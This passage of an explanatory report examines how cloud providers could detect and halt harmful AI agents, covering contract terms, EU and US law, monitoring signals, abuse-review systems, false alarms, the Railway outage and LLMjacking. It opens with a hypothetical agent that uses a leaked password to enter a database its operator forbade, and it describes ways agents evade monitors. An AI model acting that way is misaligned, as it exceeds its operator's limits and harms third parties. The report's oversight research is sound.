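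Now suppose the operator asked the agent only to collect prices from public websites and told it not to enter private systems. The agent reached a login page, found a leaked password and used it to get into the same database. The company that owns the database has suffered the same intrusion, but the operator neither ordered nor wanted it.

AWS's contract allows it to suspend an account regardless of what the operator intended. Customers are responsible for all activity under their accounts, whether or not they authorised it. The clause mentions a customer's "agents", meaning people acting on the customer's behalf, but it covers an AI agent's activity whether or not software can be an agent in that legal sense. AWS can also suspend an account over a security risk to outsiders without showing that the customer has broken any rule.

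Google's wording gives the operator more grounds to dispute a violation. It forbids use "for any unlawful" purpose, and this operator's purpose was lawful. It also bans engaging in illegal activity, but the main US law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, punishes intentional unauthorised access to a computer, so an operator who had forbidden the break-in could deny having committed that crime. A breach of the ban on violating other people's legal rights is harder to deny, because the database's owner may have a civil claim that does not depend on what the operator intended.

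Other parts of the contract weaken the operator's defence. Google Cloud makes customers responsible for any use of their accounts, and an operator who built the agent with Google's agentic tools has accepted sole responsibility for what it does. Google could also point to the operator's duty to prevent unauthorised use. This dispute would mostly happen on appeal, after the machine had stopped. It therefore makes sense for Google to stop an attack first and consider the customer's good intentions when deciding whether to restore service.

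When AWS decides whether a customer has violated its policy, it may consider the customer's ability and willingness to comply, including the steps the customer takes to prevent violations. An operator who limited an AI agent's credentials and logged its actions could cite those measures as evidence.

A customer can also be responsible for what an outsider does through its account. If the application that Modal's customer left open in the July 2026 attack had run on AWS, the customer would have been responsible for the agent's activity unless AWS's own breach of contract had caused it. AWS could have suspended the account without accusing the customer of anything.

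### A right to suspend and no duty to use it

Both contracts allow the provider to act against violations but do not require it to. AWS may investigate a suspected violation and disable the resource involved. It invites anyone to report abuse, but reporting it does not give them a right to have the machine switched off. The contract is between AWS and its customer, so the person whose computers the agent is attacking is not a party to it. If AWS did nothing about a well-documented complaint, it might lose goodwill, but it would not have broken its agreement with the customer.

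AWS's agreement imposes a stricter rule on customers than on AWS itself. A customer who learns that one of its users has violated the terms must suspend that user immediately. A company that runs a sandbox service on AWS machines therefore owes AWS a contractual duty to cut off an abusive user. A victim of the abuse cannot easily enforce this duty, but AWS can, by threatening to suspend the whole sandbox service.

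The contract also limits what AWS can lose financially, whether or not it acts. If AWS suspends an innocent business, the contract excludes liability for lost profits and for the unavailability of its services, and caps most other liability at what the customer paid for the service concerned over the previous 12 months. For a customer paying $6 a month, that is at most $72. If AWS leaves a harmful agent running and the victim sues, the customer must defend AWS against the claim and cover its losses, to the extent the law allows. This protection is worth little if the customer is a criminal who has disappeared.

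Under these terms alone, AWS has little financial reason either to suspend customers too readily or to avoid suspending them. Fines of the kind the Internet Infrastructure Coalition feared would give it a reason to suspend too readily if the liability caps stayed in place. Lawmakers could offset this by giving wrongly suspended customers a quick appeal or a claim for compensation.

Governments can also ask for a shutdown more freely than they can ask for data. AWS may end a contract immediately to comply with the law or with "requests of governmental entities", which need not be orders. But it has promised to disclose customers' content to a government only where the law or a binding order requires it. If an official telephoned AWS about a dangerous agent, AWS could lawfully terminate the contract promptly and refuse to hand over the agent's files.

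Heim and colleagues think the US government would need new legal authority to have providers halt AI workloads. It would need that authority to compel a provider, but AWS may cooperate voluntarily because its customers have already agreed to that. Those customers have also given up much of their ability to object, since the contract doesn't require the government to show its evidence to a court first.

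### Duties that the law places on hosts

European Union law goes further than the contracts by giving providers a reason to act. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, applies to companies that store information for customers, including cloud providers, if they serve people in the EU. These hosts are not liable for illegal material they do not know about. To keep this protection once it knows, a host must quickly remove the material or disable access to it. A host that does nothing risks liability for what its customer has done.

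The Act requires hosts to let anyone report illegal content electronically. A host is legally treated as knowing about the content if the report is precise and well supported, and a careful host could recognise that the content is illegal without a detailed legal study. The host must then decide on the report promptly and not arbitrarily, and tell the person who made it the outcome. The Act does not oblige hosts to search for illegal activity on their own initiative, and EU governments may not impose a general duty to monitor customers.

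These rules fit a phishing page better than a running agent. A phishing page has a web address, and anyone who opens it can see the fraud. The victim of an agent usually has only log entries with the network address an attack came from. A complaint under the Act is supposed to identify the exact location of illegal *information*, and it is unclear how far this extends to a running process that sends harmful traffic. A complaint fits the Act more easily if the agent's machine also stores stolen passwords or malware, but an outsider may have no way of knowing what is on the disk.

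The Act also protects the customer. A host that suspends an account over illegal content or a breach of its terms must generally give the customer a statement of reasons. The statement has to set out the facts, the law or contract term involved, any use of automated tools in the decision, and the ways to challenge it. It is due by the time the suspension takes effect, so it need not delay the suspension. The Act requires a formal internal appeal only from online platforms, which spread their users' content to the public, so a firm renting out private servers doesn't have to offer one.

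The United States has no general counterpart to the European notice system for hacking complaints. The nearest equivalent is the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, under which a host that wants protection from copyright claims over its customers' files must remove infringing material after a proper notice. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996) largely reduces the legal pressure on hosts to remove material. It prevents courts from treating a host as the publisher of what its customers post, and separately protects hosts that restrict material in good faith because they find it objectionable.

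Congress wrote Section 230 with online speech in mind, so a provider cannot be certain that it covers attacks launched from a rented server. The law also gives no protection from federal criminal charges, so a provider that knowingly helped an attacker could be prosecuted, though ordinary slowness in answering a complaint falls far short of knowingly helping. A victim who needs an American host to act may have to get a court order, persuade the police to intervene, or rely on the host's own policy.

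A different American law, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, limits what the provider may tell the victim. It restricts providers from disclosing the contents of customers' communications and files, with exceptions such as customer consent, legal process, or an emergency in which someone may die or be seriously injured. The Act does not stop a provider from switching off the machine. But it can keep a victim who knows the agent has stopped from finding out what it took, because that information is in the customer's logs.

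### Hosted models and the record of enforcement

Google Cloud's contract has separate suspension rules for its hosted AI services. They let Google immediately suspend a customer's use of these services on suspicion of certain violations, including reverse-engineering a model or using its output to build a competing one. Google also monitors these services more closely than a company that only rents out machines could. It runs automated classifiers on its generative AI services to detect abuse, and may log a customer's prompts if the classifiers flag something suspicious.

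These powers do not extend to a rented server on which an operator runs an open-weight model, or from which an agent calls another company's model. When an AI company bans accounts for misuse, it is using its control over a model, so its announcements of bans are not evidence of how often machine owners halt agents. Counting those bans as action by infrastructure providers would overstate what the providers do.

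The terms contain no figures on suspensions, but the Digital Services Act requires all but the smallest hosts to publish yearly reports. These give the number of notices they received, the type of illegal content alleged, the action they took and the median time it took them. The reports could show whether a provider acts on complaints. They are much less useful for tracking action against AI agents, since the Act does not require hosts to record whether a person or an AI system was operating the machine. A host that switches off a server after a hacking complaint may never learn which it was.

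## Whether providers can tell an abusive agent from an ordinary workload

AWS needs only a reasonable judgement of risk to suspend a customer, but the evidence a provider has for that judgement depends on the service it sells. A company that only rents out the machine can see who pays for it, how hard the hardware is working and where the traffic goes, while one that also runs the model can read the agent's instructions and the model's answers. Harmful agents are probably rare among a provider's customers, so in either case most of the alarms can be false even if the detector seldom errs.

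### What the owner of a rented machine can observe

Providers already collect a lot of data for billing, maintenance and fraud prevention. Heim and colleagues listed this data, drawing on providers' privacy policies and conversations with the companies. The table below applies their list to agents and adds control-panel requests and complaints from outsiders.

| Signal | What the provider learns | Where it falls short |
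|---|---|---|
| Customer and payment details | Name, card, billing address, device, and the addresses the customer logs in from | A customer can fake many of these, and an intruder in someone else's account inherits genuine ones |
| Billing records | Which machines the customer rented and for how long | Very hard to falsify, but a small server running an agent looks like any other small server |
| Resource use | Processor and GPU load, memory traffic, power consumption | An agent's loop barely uses the machine |
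| Network flows | Which addresses the machine contacts, when, and how much data it exchanges | Encryption hides the contents, and a relay hides the real destination |
| Control-panel calls | Every request to create, change or delete a machine | Ordinary automation makes the same requests |
| Abuse reports | That an outsider objects, and usually the time and network address | A victim has to notice the harm and report it |

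Customer details did not help in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, because the agent was using an innocent customer's application.

A control-panel call is a request to the provider's management system, for example to start ten machines. The provider has to receive the request to carry it out, so the customer can't conceal it. These calls are useful for detecting stolen accounts. If a florist's account has run one web server for three years and orders eight-GPU servers in five countries overnight, something is probably wrong. Control-panel calls reveal much less about an agent that stays on the one machine its operator rented for it.

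Complaints are more useful than the other signals for identifying abusive agents, because whether traffic counts as an attack often depends on who agreed to it. A security firm testing a client's servers may send the same requests as an agent breaking into them, and the provider can see the requests but not the contract that authorizes the test. The owner of the servers knows whether it gave permission. If the owner complains, the provider can check its network records for traffic to the owner's address at the stated time, without opening the customer's disk. A match confirms that the two machines were in contact, but a malicious complainant could still lie about the harm.

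### Why cryptocurrency mining is easier to recognise

Providers have long dealt with people who mine cryptocurrency on stolen or fraudulently opened accounts. Miners earn coins by repeating a calculation until a result passes a test, so their machines run at a high, steady load day and night. A mining machine also usually exchanges short, regular messages with a mining pool, a service that divides the work among many miners and shares out the reward. Many pools' addresses and message formats are public, so a provider can look for them.

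A miner can send messages through a relay or run the processor at half speed to look less conspicuous, but running at half speed roughly halves the miner's income.

Mining is also simpler to judge once the provider has found it. Google Cloud forbids mining without its approval, so finding a miner is normally enough to establish a violation. Running an agent is allowed, so even if the provider could identify every agent on its machines, it would still have to find out what each one was doing.

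An agent's network traffic looks much like that of chatbots, price-comparison sites and backup scripts, which also call web services over encrypted connections. An agent running on a $6 server leaves the processor idle most of the time. If the agent uses a leaked password to get into a database, the provider may see only another connection to a remote server.

Harmful agents are easier to detect when they probe thousands of addresses for weaknesses or send a flood of email, because providers already know these patterns from ordinary hackers and spammers. Providers can act on them without knowing whether an AI model is involved. Quiet, targeted intrusions and frauds are harder to detect, and a complaint may be the only clear sign of them.

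### What encryption hides and what traffic still reveals

Agents normally use encrypted connections to reach models and websites, so the provider cannot read the contents. It can still see the addresses, the packet sizes and the time between packets, which researchers have found reveal a surprising amount.

*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) examines encrypted traffic between users and AI models in the cloud. It reduces each traffic recording to 176 statistics, such as packet lengths, bursts and idle periods. Different models answer the same prompt at different speeds and in different rhythms, so an eavesdropper can work out which model is answering. A single model's timing also varies with the category of the prompt.

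*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) extends the idea to agents, whose tool use produces distinctive patterns. Its method, AgentPrint, identified which agent had produced a recording with an F1 score of 0.866, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how companies can find agents that their staff run without permission. An F1 score combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of true cases that the method finds, and a perfect score is 1. The patterns appear only when the agent does its specialised work. If someone asks an email-writing agent a casual health question, the exchange produces no distinctive pattern.

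AgentPrint treats identifying agents from their traffic as a threat to users' privacy, but a provider could apply the same technique to its own network. It could then probably tell which agent a customer was running, but not what the agent was being used for. An operator can use the same email agent to answer customers or to defraud them, and the traffic could look similar in both cases.

A company's security team has a better view of the machines it manages than a cloud provider has of its customers' virtual machines. *Detecting Shadow AI* suggests a rule that raises an alarm when a program looks up a model company's address and then starts a command shell. The rule requires monitoring software inside the operating system. A cloud provider might see the lookup, but it would not see the shell start inside a customer's virtual machine. The rule would also flag many ordinary coding assistants,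 which is acceptable for an employer that wants to know about every agent but not for a provider deciding whom to suspend.

Confidential computing hides more, because the protected part of the chip keeps code and data secret even from the owner of the hardware. The provider cannot examine an agent's memory but can still see the bill, the power consumption and the network traffic.

The proofs that Heim and colleagues hope to get from this technology require the customer's cooperation, which a criminal is unlikely to offer. Proof that a machine runs an approved agent program would also give the provider little information about the instructions the operator sends later.

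### What research on classifying workloads has shown

Heim and colleagues report experiments that distinguished types of AI model with 95% accuracy. They also report that other researchers classified scientific computing jobs with similar accuracy, in some cases from power consumption alone. Most recent work is on detecting whether a GPU is training a model, because proposed rules would restrict large training runs.

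*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses readings that GPUs already report, so the measurement doesn't slow the customer's work. Its data cover 93 training jobs, 40 inference jobs (in which a finished model answers requests) and 19 jobs unrelated to AI. The researchers disguised 59 of the training jobs as something else. Another method, WAVE, recognised inference with 87% to 93% accuracy, but it relied on detailed counters that added an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%, which no commercial provider could impose on customers.

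*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* also cites an earlier study of a Microsoft Azure fleet that found systematic differences between the power patterns of training and inference. This makes the approach more believable for commercial use, because a real data centre runs a much wider mix of jobs than a laboratory experiment does.

Deliberate disguise remains the main difficulty. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports that readings taken once a second reliably reveal training if the operator isn't hiding it, but that detection is harder if the operator disguises training as inference. The researchers therefore attached an inspector-owned probe to a GPU's power supply. The probe can take millions of readings a second, and the operator cannot alter them from the GPU. The researchers recorded 1,610 traces with it, 680 of them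 from attempts at deception.

These methods are of little use for identifying abusive agents. An agent that runs an open-weight model on rented GPUs is doing inference whether it is sorting invoices or stealing passwords. If the model runs elsewhere, the agent's own small server has no GPU to measure. Disguising an agent may also cost less than disguising a huge training run, which wastes expensive computing. An agent that needs only a fraction of its server can use the spare capacity for disguise.

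Classification could still expose a false declaration. Heim and colleagues suggest asking customers with very large orders what they intend to run, checking the answer automatically, and following up where the result is uncertain. If a provider extended this to single GPU servers, it might find that a customer who declared film rendering was running a language model. That would be reason to question the customer, but hardly enough to suspend them, since honest customers also change their plans.

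### Abuse monitoring where the provider runs the model

A company that hosts the model can see far more of what an agent is doing. Each request from an agent usually contains the operator's instructions, the steps taken so far and the result of the latest one. The company could therefore see, for example, that an agent has found a password and is about to try it on someone else's server. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all monitor their hosted models for abuse, but they differ in what they store and who may read it.

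Until mid-2026, Amazon Bedrock relied on software alone to detect abuse. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described classifiers that assign each prompt and answer a type of harm and a level of confidence. AWS used these scores to look for recurring behaviour. It did not store the prompts or answers, and no employee could read them.

That June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came to Bedrock on different conditions. Customers had to let AWS send their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have staff review them, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). AWS said this would help Anthropic find misuse "not visible from a single exchange", in an announcement TomAnthony quoted in *AWS Bedrock to require sharing data with Anthropic for Mythos*. This is especially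 relevant to agents, because a break-in may take dozens of steps, and a request to list some files or test a login looks like routine administration when a classifier checks it alone.

AWS has since taken over the reviewing. The European edition of AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS does not share customers' content with model developers today. For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days for automated analysis, and its staff may read what the classifiers flag. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only flagged traffic. AWS stores no prompts for many other models on Bedrock, including Claude Opus 4.8, so an investigator who learned of an attack a week later would have no transcript to read.

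Microsoft monitors the use of OpenAI models on Azure for patterns of abuse over time. Classifiers first score harmful content in prompts and answers. Other software then assesses how often such content appears, how severe it is and whether the customer seems to intend it. Repeated attempts to get round the model's safety rules, for example, raise the score. A second AI model may review a sample of the suspicious exchanges, and an employee may step in if the automated review's confidence is too low. Microsoft then emails the customer, who can usually explain or fix the problem before losing access, unless the abuse is severe or recurring.

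Customers with very sensitive data can apply to Microsoft to switch off the storage and human review. Microsoft considers applications only from customers who are managed by one of its account teams or belong to an eligible programme. It warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. Microsoft may continue the automated checks for approved customers, and may ask them to accept human review again if it finds signs of serious abuse.

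Google Cloud's rules for logging prompts depend on the model. For Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI", the company may store a customer's prompts for up to 90 days if its classifiers detect something suspicious, and authorised employees may assess them. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default. For the Anthropic and OpenAI models that it classes as "Advanced AI", Google Cloud logs every prompt and response for up to 30 days, and both Google and the developers run automated tools on the logs. The same rules apply to some less powerful Claude models when customers use them under Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Knowing in advance which customers do security work makes a provider less likely to mistake them for intruders.

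All three companies therefore reserve their closest monitoring for certain models or lift part of it for certain customers. A hospital or bank, for example, may need an exemption because it can't let outsiders read its prompts. But someone who steals such a customer's credentials to run AI models, a practice known as LLMjacking, could also benefit from the exemption. None of the documentation gives figures for how much abuse the systems catch or how often they wrongly flag a customer.

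A managed agent runtime falls between renting out a machine and hosting a model. The provider starts and ends the sessions, so it knows how many there are and how long they last. How much more it could learn depends on the design. For example, Microsoft stores the message history when customers use certain agent features, and Anthropic's Managed Agents keeps a log of every session's events. Providers can also monitor models that customers have customised. AWS runs automated classifiers on some versions of its Nova models that customers deploy themselves, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

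### Why most alarms can be false

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms when its target is very rare. Suppose a provider runs 1,000,000 workloads, of which 100 are abusive agents (these numbers are invented). A detector that catches 99% of the abusive workloads and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would flag 99 abusive workloads and about 1,000 ordinary ones.

In a hypothetical pool of one million workloads, 100 are abusive agents. A detector that finds 99 of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other workloads would raise roughly 1,100 alarms, about 1,000 of them false. If the provider automatically suspended every flagged workload, about ten in every eleven suspensions would be mistakes.

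The share of alarms that are correct follows from this formula:

correct share = (abusive workloads × catch rate) ÷ (abusive workloads × catch rate + innocent workloads × false-alarm rate)

Catching the one agent the detector missed would barely change the result, because innocent workloads outnumber abusive ones by about 10,000 to one. Reducing the false-alarm rate or starting with a group where abuse is more common helps much more. The table shows both effects, again with invented numbers.

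| Invented case | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 workloads, 100 abusive; 99% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 99 | About 1,000 | 9% |
| The same workloads; 95% caught, 5% false alarms | 95 | About 50,000 | 0.2% |
| The same workloads; 99% caught, 0.01% false alarms | 99 | About 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 workloads named in complaints, 500 abusive; 99% caught, 0.1% false alarms | 495 | Fewer than 1 | Over 99% |

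Heim and colleagues thought a 5% false alarm rate might be too high for reporting customers to a regulator. It would be far too high for suspending them automatically.

In the example, complaints improve the results so much because half of the workloads they name are abusive, compared with one in 10,000 overall. The real improvement would probably be smaller, because innocent machines that attract complaints, such as those of security researchers, are also most likely to confuse a detector. Still, the example supports using automated detection to check complaints before using it to scan every customer's workloads.

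Counting workloads also understates the damage, because a single account can hold one person's hobby project or the businesses of thousands of people.

### The Railway suspension of 19 May 2026

Railway is a hosting company whose customers put their software online without managing servers. It has more than three million users, who run around ten million services and databases, according to TechRadar's *We are livid and still trying to get all the details* (2026). In May 2026 Railway ran them on its own hardware, AWS and Google Cloud. TechRadar, citing The Register, reported that Railway paid Google Cloud an eight-figure sum a year.

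On 19 May an automated Google Cloud action suspended Railway's main account along with many others. Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026) describes the suspension as incorrect. The suspension stopped Railway's dashboard, databases and management system, as well as all its customers' software on Google's machines.

Railway's monitoring raised the first alarm at 22:10 UTC, and its engineers identified the suspension as the cause at 22:19. They filed an urgent ticket at 22:22 and contacted their account manager at Google. Google restored access to the account at 22:29. Elsewhere in the report, Khanduri and De Arkland give 22:20 as the time of the suspension, which is after the diagnosis, so at least one of these times must be wrong. The suspension lasted between nine and about twenty minutes.

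The outage lasted about eight hours. When Google restored access, every virtual machine was still off and the disks were unreachable. The first disk came back at 23:09 and the last at 23:54. The network took longer, and machines began to recover only at about 01:30. Railway then restarted its own services in stages so the backlog wouldn't overwhelm them. It declared the outage over at 06:14 and kept watching for problems until 07:58.

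The damage also spread to machines that Google did not own. Railway's network kept temporary copies of the routes to each customer's software and refreshed them from a system on Google Cloud. When those copies began to expire at 22:35, visitors could no longer reach software on AWS and Railway's own hardware, even though it was still running. During the recovery, the code-hosting service GitHub limited Railway's requests because of a sudden surge, which blocked some logins and updates.

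The companies' versions differ on whether Google gave a warning. Khanduri and De Arkland write that Google did not contact individual customers before the restriction. TechRadar learned that Google had seen a surge of abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining, across many accounts and had warned the affected users of suspicious activity and possible lock-outs. Both versions could be true if Google warned only the accounts it had good reason to suspect and Railway's was not among them, or if an automated message never reached anyone at Railway who could act on it. Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage.

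According to TechRadar, Railway also complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage. This is hard to reconcile with Railway's own timeline, in which access returned seven minutes after the urgent ticket. The complaint may refer to help with the disks and the network, which took much longer.

Railway accepted part of the blame because its design had let one supplier's decision take down everything. It said it would remove the dependency, spread its databases across AWS and its own hardware, and use Google Cloud only as a backup for the services that carry customers' traffic. InfoQ quotes one business customer that had already made an emergency move to Azure.

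There is no sign that an AI agent was involved. The case is relevant because mining is among the easiest abuses to recognise, yet a sweep aimed largely at mining still hit a major customer by mistake. Google has not said what made Railway look suspicious. Hosting companies may be especially likely to be suspended by mistake, because everything their customers do appears under the hosting company's name. One miner among Railway's users could in principle have made the whole account look abusive. The case does not show how often Google makes mistakes, since neither company said how many of the other suspensions were justified.

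### Reducing mistakes and what it costs in speed

Human review would probably have caught the Railway error, since an employee would have noticed the size and history of the account, but review also delays action. In the invented example with 1,100 alarms, if each review took 15 minutes, ten reviewers working continuously would need more than 27 hours to clear the queue. They could review the most dangerous alarms first, but a harmful agent with a low score might then run for a day. Review also works better for hosted models, where the reviewer can read the conversation. Someone reviewing a rented server sees only the outside signals that the detector has already used.

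Providers can save reviewers' time by requiring approval only for the suspensions that would do the most damage. For example, they could require a person to approve any suspension of a customer above a certain size. This would delay few cases, but intruders also use large customers' accounts, and their agents would keep running until someone approved the suspension.

Throttling means restricting a customer's resources without cutting off service. The provider can do it within seconds and reverse it easily. It works well against mining, because a miner with a tenth of the computing power earns about a tenth as much. Reducing computing power hardly affects an agent whose model runs elsewhere. Limiting new outgoing connections would hinder an agent that scans thousands of machines, but it would not stop one that is already inside a single victim's network.

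For a suspected attack in progress, blocking the machine's outgoing traffic would be more effective than a suspension and about as fast. A mistaken block still takes the customer offline, but the machine stays on with its disks attached, so the provider may be able to restore service in minutes. Railway spent most of its outage restoring disks, machines and network connections after Google had reinstated its account.

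Contacting a large customer before suspending it lets the customer deal with the problem itself. If one of Railway's users had been mining, Railway could have removed that user and kept everyone else online. A telephone call to a known contact might delay the halt by 15 minutes, whereas an email can go unread all night. Like Google's warnings to project owners, the call makes less sense when the provider suspects the account holder. It also favours customers big enough to have an account manager, and small businesses would still learn of their suspension when their websites stopped working.

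A fast appeal doesn't delay the halt, because the provider hears it after halting the workload. Railway in effect had one and regained access minutes after contacting Google, but it was still down for most of the night. An appeal therefore helps much more if the provider keeps the machines, disks and network settings ready to resume for a few hours. Attackers can appeal too, and a provider that restores accounts within minutes has little time to check whether an appeal is truthful. If it restores an attacker's account, the agent can resume quickly as well.

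## How long abusive workloads run before they are stopped

Reviewing alarms and phoning customers add to the time it takes to stop an abusive workload, but they are often a small part of the total. Providers don't appear to publish how long it takes to stop AI agents, so the evidence comes from stolen cloud accounts, websites that spread malware, and a few agents that ran out of control. In these cases the time ranges from minutes to weeks, and it depends heavily on who notices the harm and whether that person can switch anything off.

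### The steps between the first harm and the halt

Four delays make up the total:

time to halt = detection + tracing + decision + execution

An abusive workload is detected when someone notices the harm. This may be the provider, the customer whose account is running the workload, or the victim of an attack.

Tracing means finding the account responsible. A victim usually starts with a network address, and public registries list which company runs that address and where to send complaints. The company then looks up which customer held the address at the exact time of the abuse, since another customer may hold it an hour later. If the customer is itself a sandbox or hosting company, it has to repeat the search among its own users.

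The decision to stop a workload can take seconds if software makes it, or days if a complaint waits in a queue. Shutting the workload down is usually the shortest step, since AWS can force a virtual machine off within minutes. Some shutdowns take longer. AgentCore sessions, for example, can run for up to eight hours after someone deletes the runtime.

Speeding up a single step may barely shorten the time an abusive workload runs. Suppose a victim notices an intrusion after six hours, takes another hour to find the right provider, and waits two days for the provider to decide to stop the workload, which then takes five minutes. Stopping it in five seconds would save less than five minutes, while deciding within an hour of the complaint would save nearly two days.

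An agent with copies at several providers keeps running until the last provider stops it. If one company halts its copy in two hours and another takes three days, the agent has run for three days. The delay is longer if the victim learns of the second company only after the first has investigated.

### How fast hosts act on complaints

Detailed public measurements of complaint handling are old. URLhaus, which collects the addresses of websites spreading malware, began sending automatic complaints to hosting companies in June 2018. abuse.ch's *Measuring Reaction Time of Abuse Desks* (2018), by the founder of URLhaus, found that reported sites stayed online for an average of 3 days, 2 hours and 33 minutes after a complaint, based on 38,924 complaints.

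Of more than 600 hosting companies, 104 took less than six hours on average to take down a reported site, and 13 of those took less than an hour. The fastest host took 19 minutes and the slowest nearly 20 days, but each had taken down only one site, so the averages for large hosts are more informative. OVH, a French cloud company, averaged 2 days and 8 hours. DigitalOcean, which rents out the kind of $6 server that can run an agent, averaged 3 days and 14 hours and had 295 reported sites still online.

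abuse.ch published averages and no medians, so the typical case could be much quicker. If nine sites go offline in 12 hours and a tenth takes 26 days, the average is about three days, although nine victims out of ten waited half a day. There is also a bias in the other direction. The calculation covered only sites that had gone offline, and some had been online for more than three months.

By January 2019, abuse.ch (2019) put hosts' average response time at 8 days and 10 hours, and DigitalOcean's at 6 days and 12 hours. Hosts may have become slower since the autumn of 2018, but a longer measurement period would raise the average anyway. The founder had been timing hosts for only about two months that autumn, so no completed case could have lasted longer than that.

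Some complaints never reached anyone who could act on them. Addresses in the public registries were out of date, and mailboxes were full. Some hosts' spam filters blocked complaints because they contained a link to malware. Other hosts accepted messages only from their own customers, or required a web form that an automatic system couldn't fill in. A victim reporting an agent could lose days to the same problems before the host started to consider the complaint.

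These figures are historical and don't concern agents. In some cases the site's owner, rather than the host, may have removed the malware. A complaint about malware is also easier to check than one about an agent, because anyone can open the link and examine the file. But a host may prioritize an attack in progress over a malicious file.

The 2018 average would still be a very slow response to an agent. An agent that took one action every ten seconds could take about 26,800 actions in that time, and more than 2,000 in six hours. Stopping every copy would take longer if the operator used several hosts. If the operator placed copies with three companies picked at random from the URLhaus ranking, the chance that all three averaged under six hours would be roughly one in 200.

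More recent data show how many abusive servers were found, but not how long they took to be removed. Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malware, lists botnet control servers, which criminals use to direct machines they have infected. A botnet control server is more like an agent's small server than a malware download is, because both servers are machines running a program that sends out commands. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update* counted 21,425 botnet control servers in the second half of 2025, up 24% from the first half. Spamhaus also ranks hosts by the number of newly found servers. This ranking reflects how well hosts vet customers, and Spamhaus warns that it does not reflect how quickly they deal with complaints.

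The number of servers still live is more useful here. Arnold (2026), in *Botnet Spotlight*, reported that live control servers fell by 43% at Amazon, 41% at Google and 46% at Alibaba in the second half of 2025, and took this as a sign of better abuse handling. Dividing the change in live servers by the change in new ones gives a rough check, because

live servers ≈ new servers per month × average months each one stays live

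At Alibaba, new control servers rose by 16% while live ones fell by 46%, which implies that their average lifetime dropped to about 47% of what it was (0.54 ÷ 1.16). At Amazon, where new ones rose by 8%, it dropped to about 53%. This calculation assumes fairly steady numbers, and criminals may have abandoned some servers themselves, but the results suggest that both companies had become considerably faster at stopping these servers. The improvement can't be calculated in hours from these figures.

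Not every provider improved. Arnold found that both new and live control servers increased significantly at DigitalOcean, Contabo and ColoCrossing, which all rent out servers, and urged their abuse teams to do more. Some hosts, known as "bulletproof" hosts, knowingly tolerate abuse. In January 2026 a service reselling stolen access to AI models was operating from one that had drawn thousands of complaints, according to Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks*. Complaints to such a host may never get a workload stopped.

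### What hosts report about their own speed

The median response times in the yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act should fill part of this gap. AWS's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) and the *DSA Transparency Report 2025* (2026) from Advanced Hosting, a smaller company that rents out servers and cloud infrastructure, both cover all of 2025.

Even a very short median in such a report would leave out most of the time to halt, because the host starts counting when a notice arrives, and the harm may have gone on for days by then. A median also does not show how long the slowest cases took, and those matter most when an agent has copies in several places. Notices of illegal content are usually about a page or a file, so a host that removes phishing pages within an hour could report a short median even if it takes a week to act on a report of an intrusion.

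An outsider judging how providers deal with harmful agents would need to know how long providers take to halt a workload after a hacking complaint, measured separately from other complaints and including the slowest tenth of cases and the unresolved ones. It would also help to know how often providers acted before anyone complained. Providers could measure both without finding out whether an AI model was involved.

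### Stolen access to AI models

LLMjacking cases provide better evidence of how quickly abuse can be stopped. The victim is the provider's customer, who receives the bill and can cancel the stolen key without having to persuade anyone else.

Google Threat Intelligence Group published *The Rise of LLMJacking*, written with incident investigators from Google's subsidiary Mandiant, on 2 November 2026. In the report's largest case, an intruder made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in less than eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. That is at least 62,500 calls and roughly $125,000 an hour. Each call cost nearly $2 on average, which suggests expensive models and long inputs or answers.

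The intruder was supplying Jet Night, an underground service that sold unlimited access to AI models for about $60 a month, while legitimate subscriptions cost $100 to $250. Jet Night announced several outages to its customers. Google's researchers think these probably happened because victims had discovered the break-ins and revoked their keys, which would mean the victims stopped the abuse. Neither Help Net Security nor Infosecurity Magazine's *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* identifies who ended the million-dollar case or credits a cloud provider with stopping any abuse.

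The eight hours also covers only the burst, and the intruder may have had access for longer. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victims' alarms. Other intruders created extra accounts so they could return. Revoking the key used for the expensive calls would not shut these intruders out.

Automatic limits can act much faster than a customer. Shivam's *Attackers are hijacking company AI, using stolen access to run up bills* reports that an intruder in a May 2026 theft sent nearly 200,000 requests in two minutes before throttling limited further activity. CrowdStrike, a security company, investigated the theft. At that rate, the 500,000 calls in Google's case would have taken about five minutes. Throttling slowed the intruder but did not remove their access, so somebody still had to revoke it.

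Most of these figures describe calls to a hosted model, and the callers may have been people chatting through a resale service. The figures therefore measure how fast a company can spend money on AI and how long it takes to notice, rather than how long a harmful agent keeps a rented machine.

A few of the thefts involved agents. ITmedia's *LLM乗っ取りでサイバー攻撃者がコスト節約* (September 2026) describes a case from an earlier Google report. An intruder used a leaked token to enter an organisation's Google Cloud environment, set up an autonomous AI system and ran it on several large virtual machines at the victim's expense. TechRadar's *Hackers are using 'LLMjacking attacks' to hijack company AI usage* quotes an account of another intruder, who installed a program that queried a model for instructions and ran commands locally. Neither article gives the time from break-in to halt.

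### Runaway agents with no attacker

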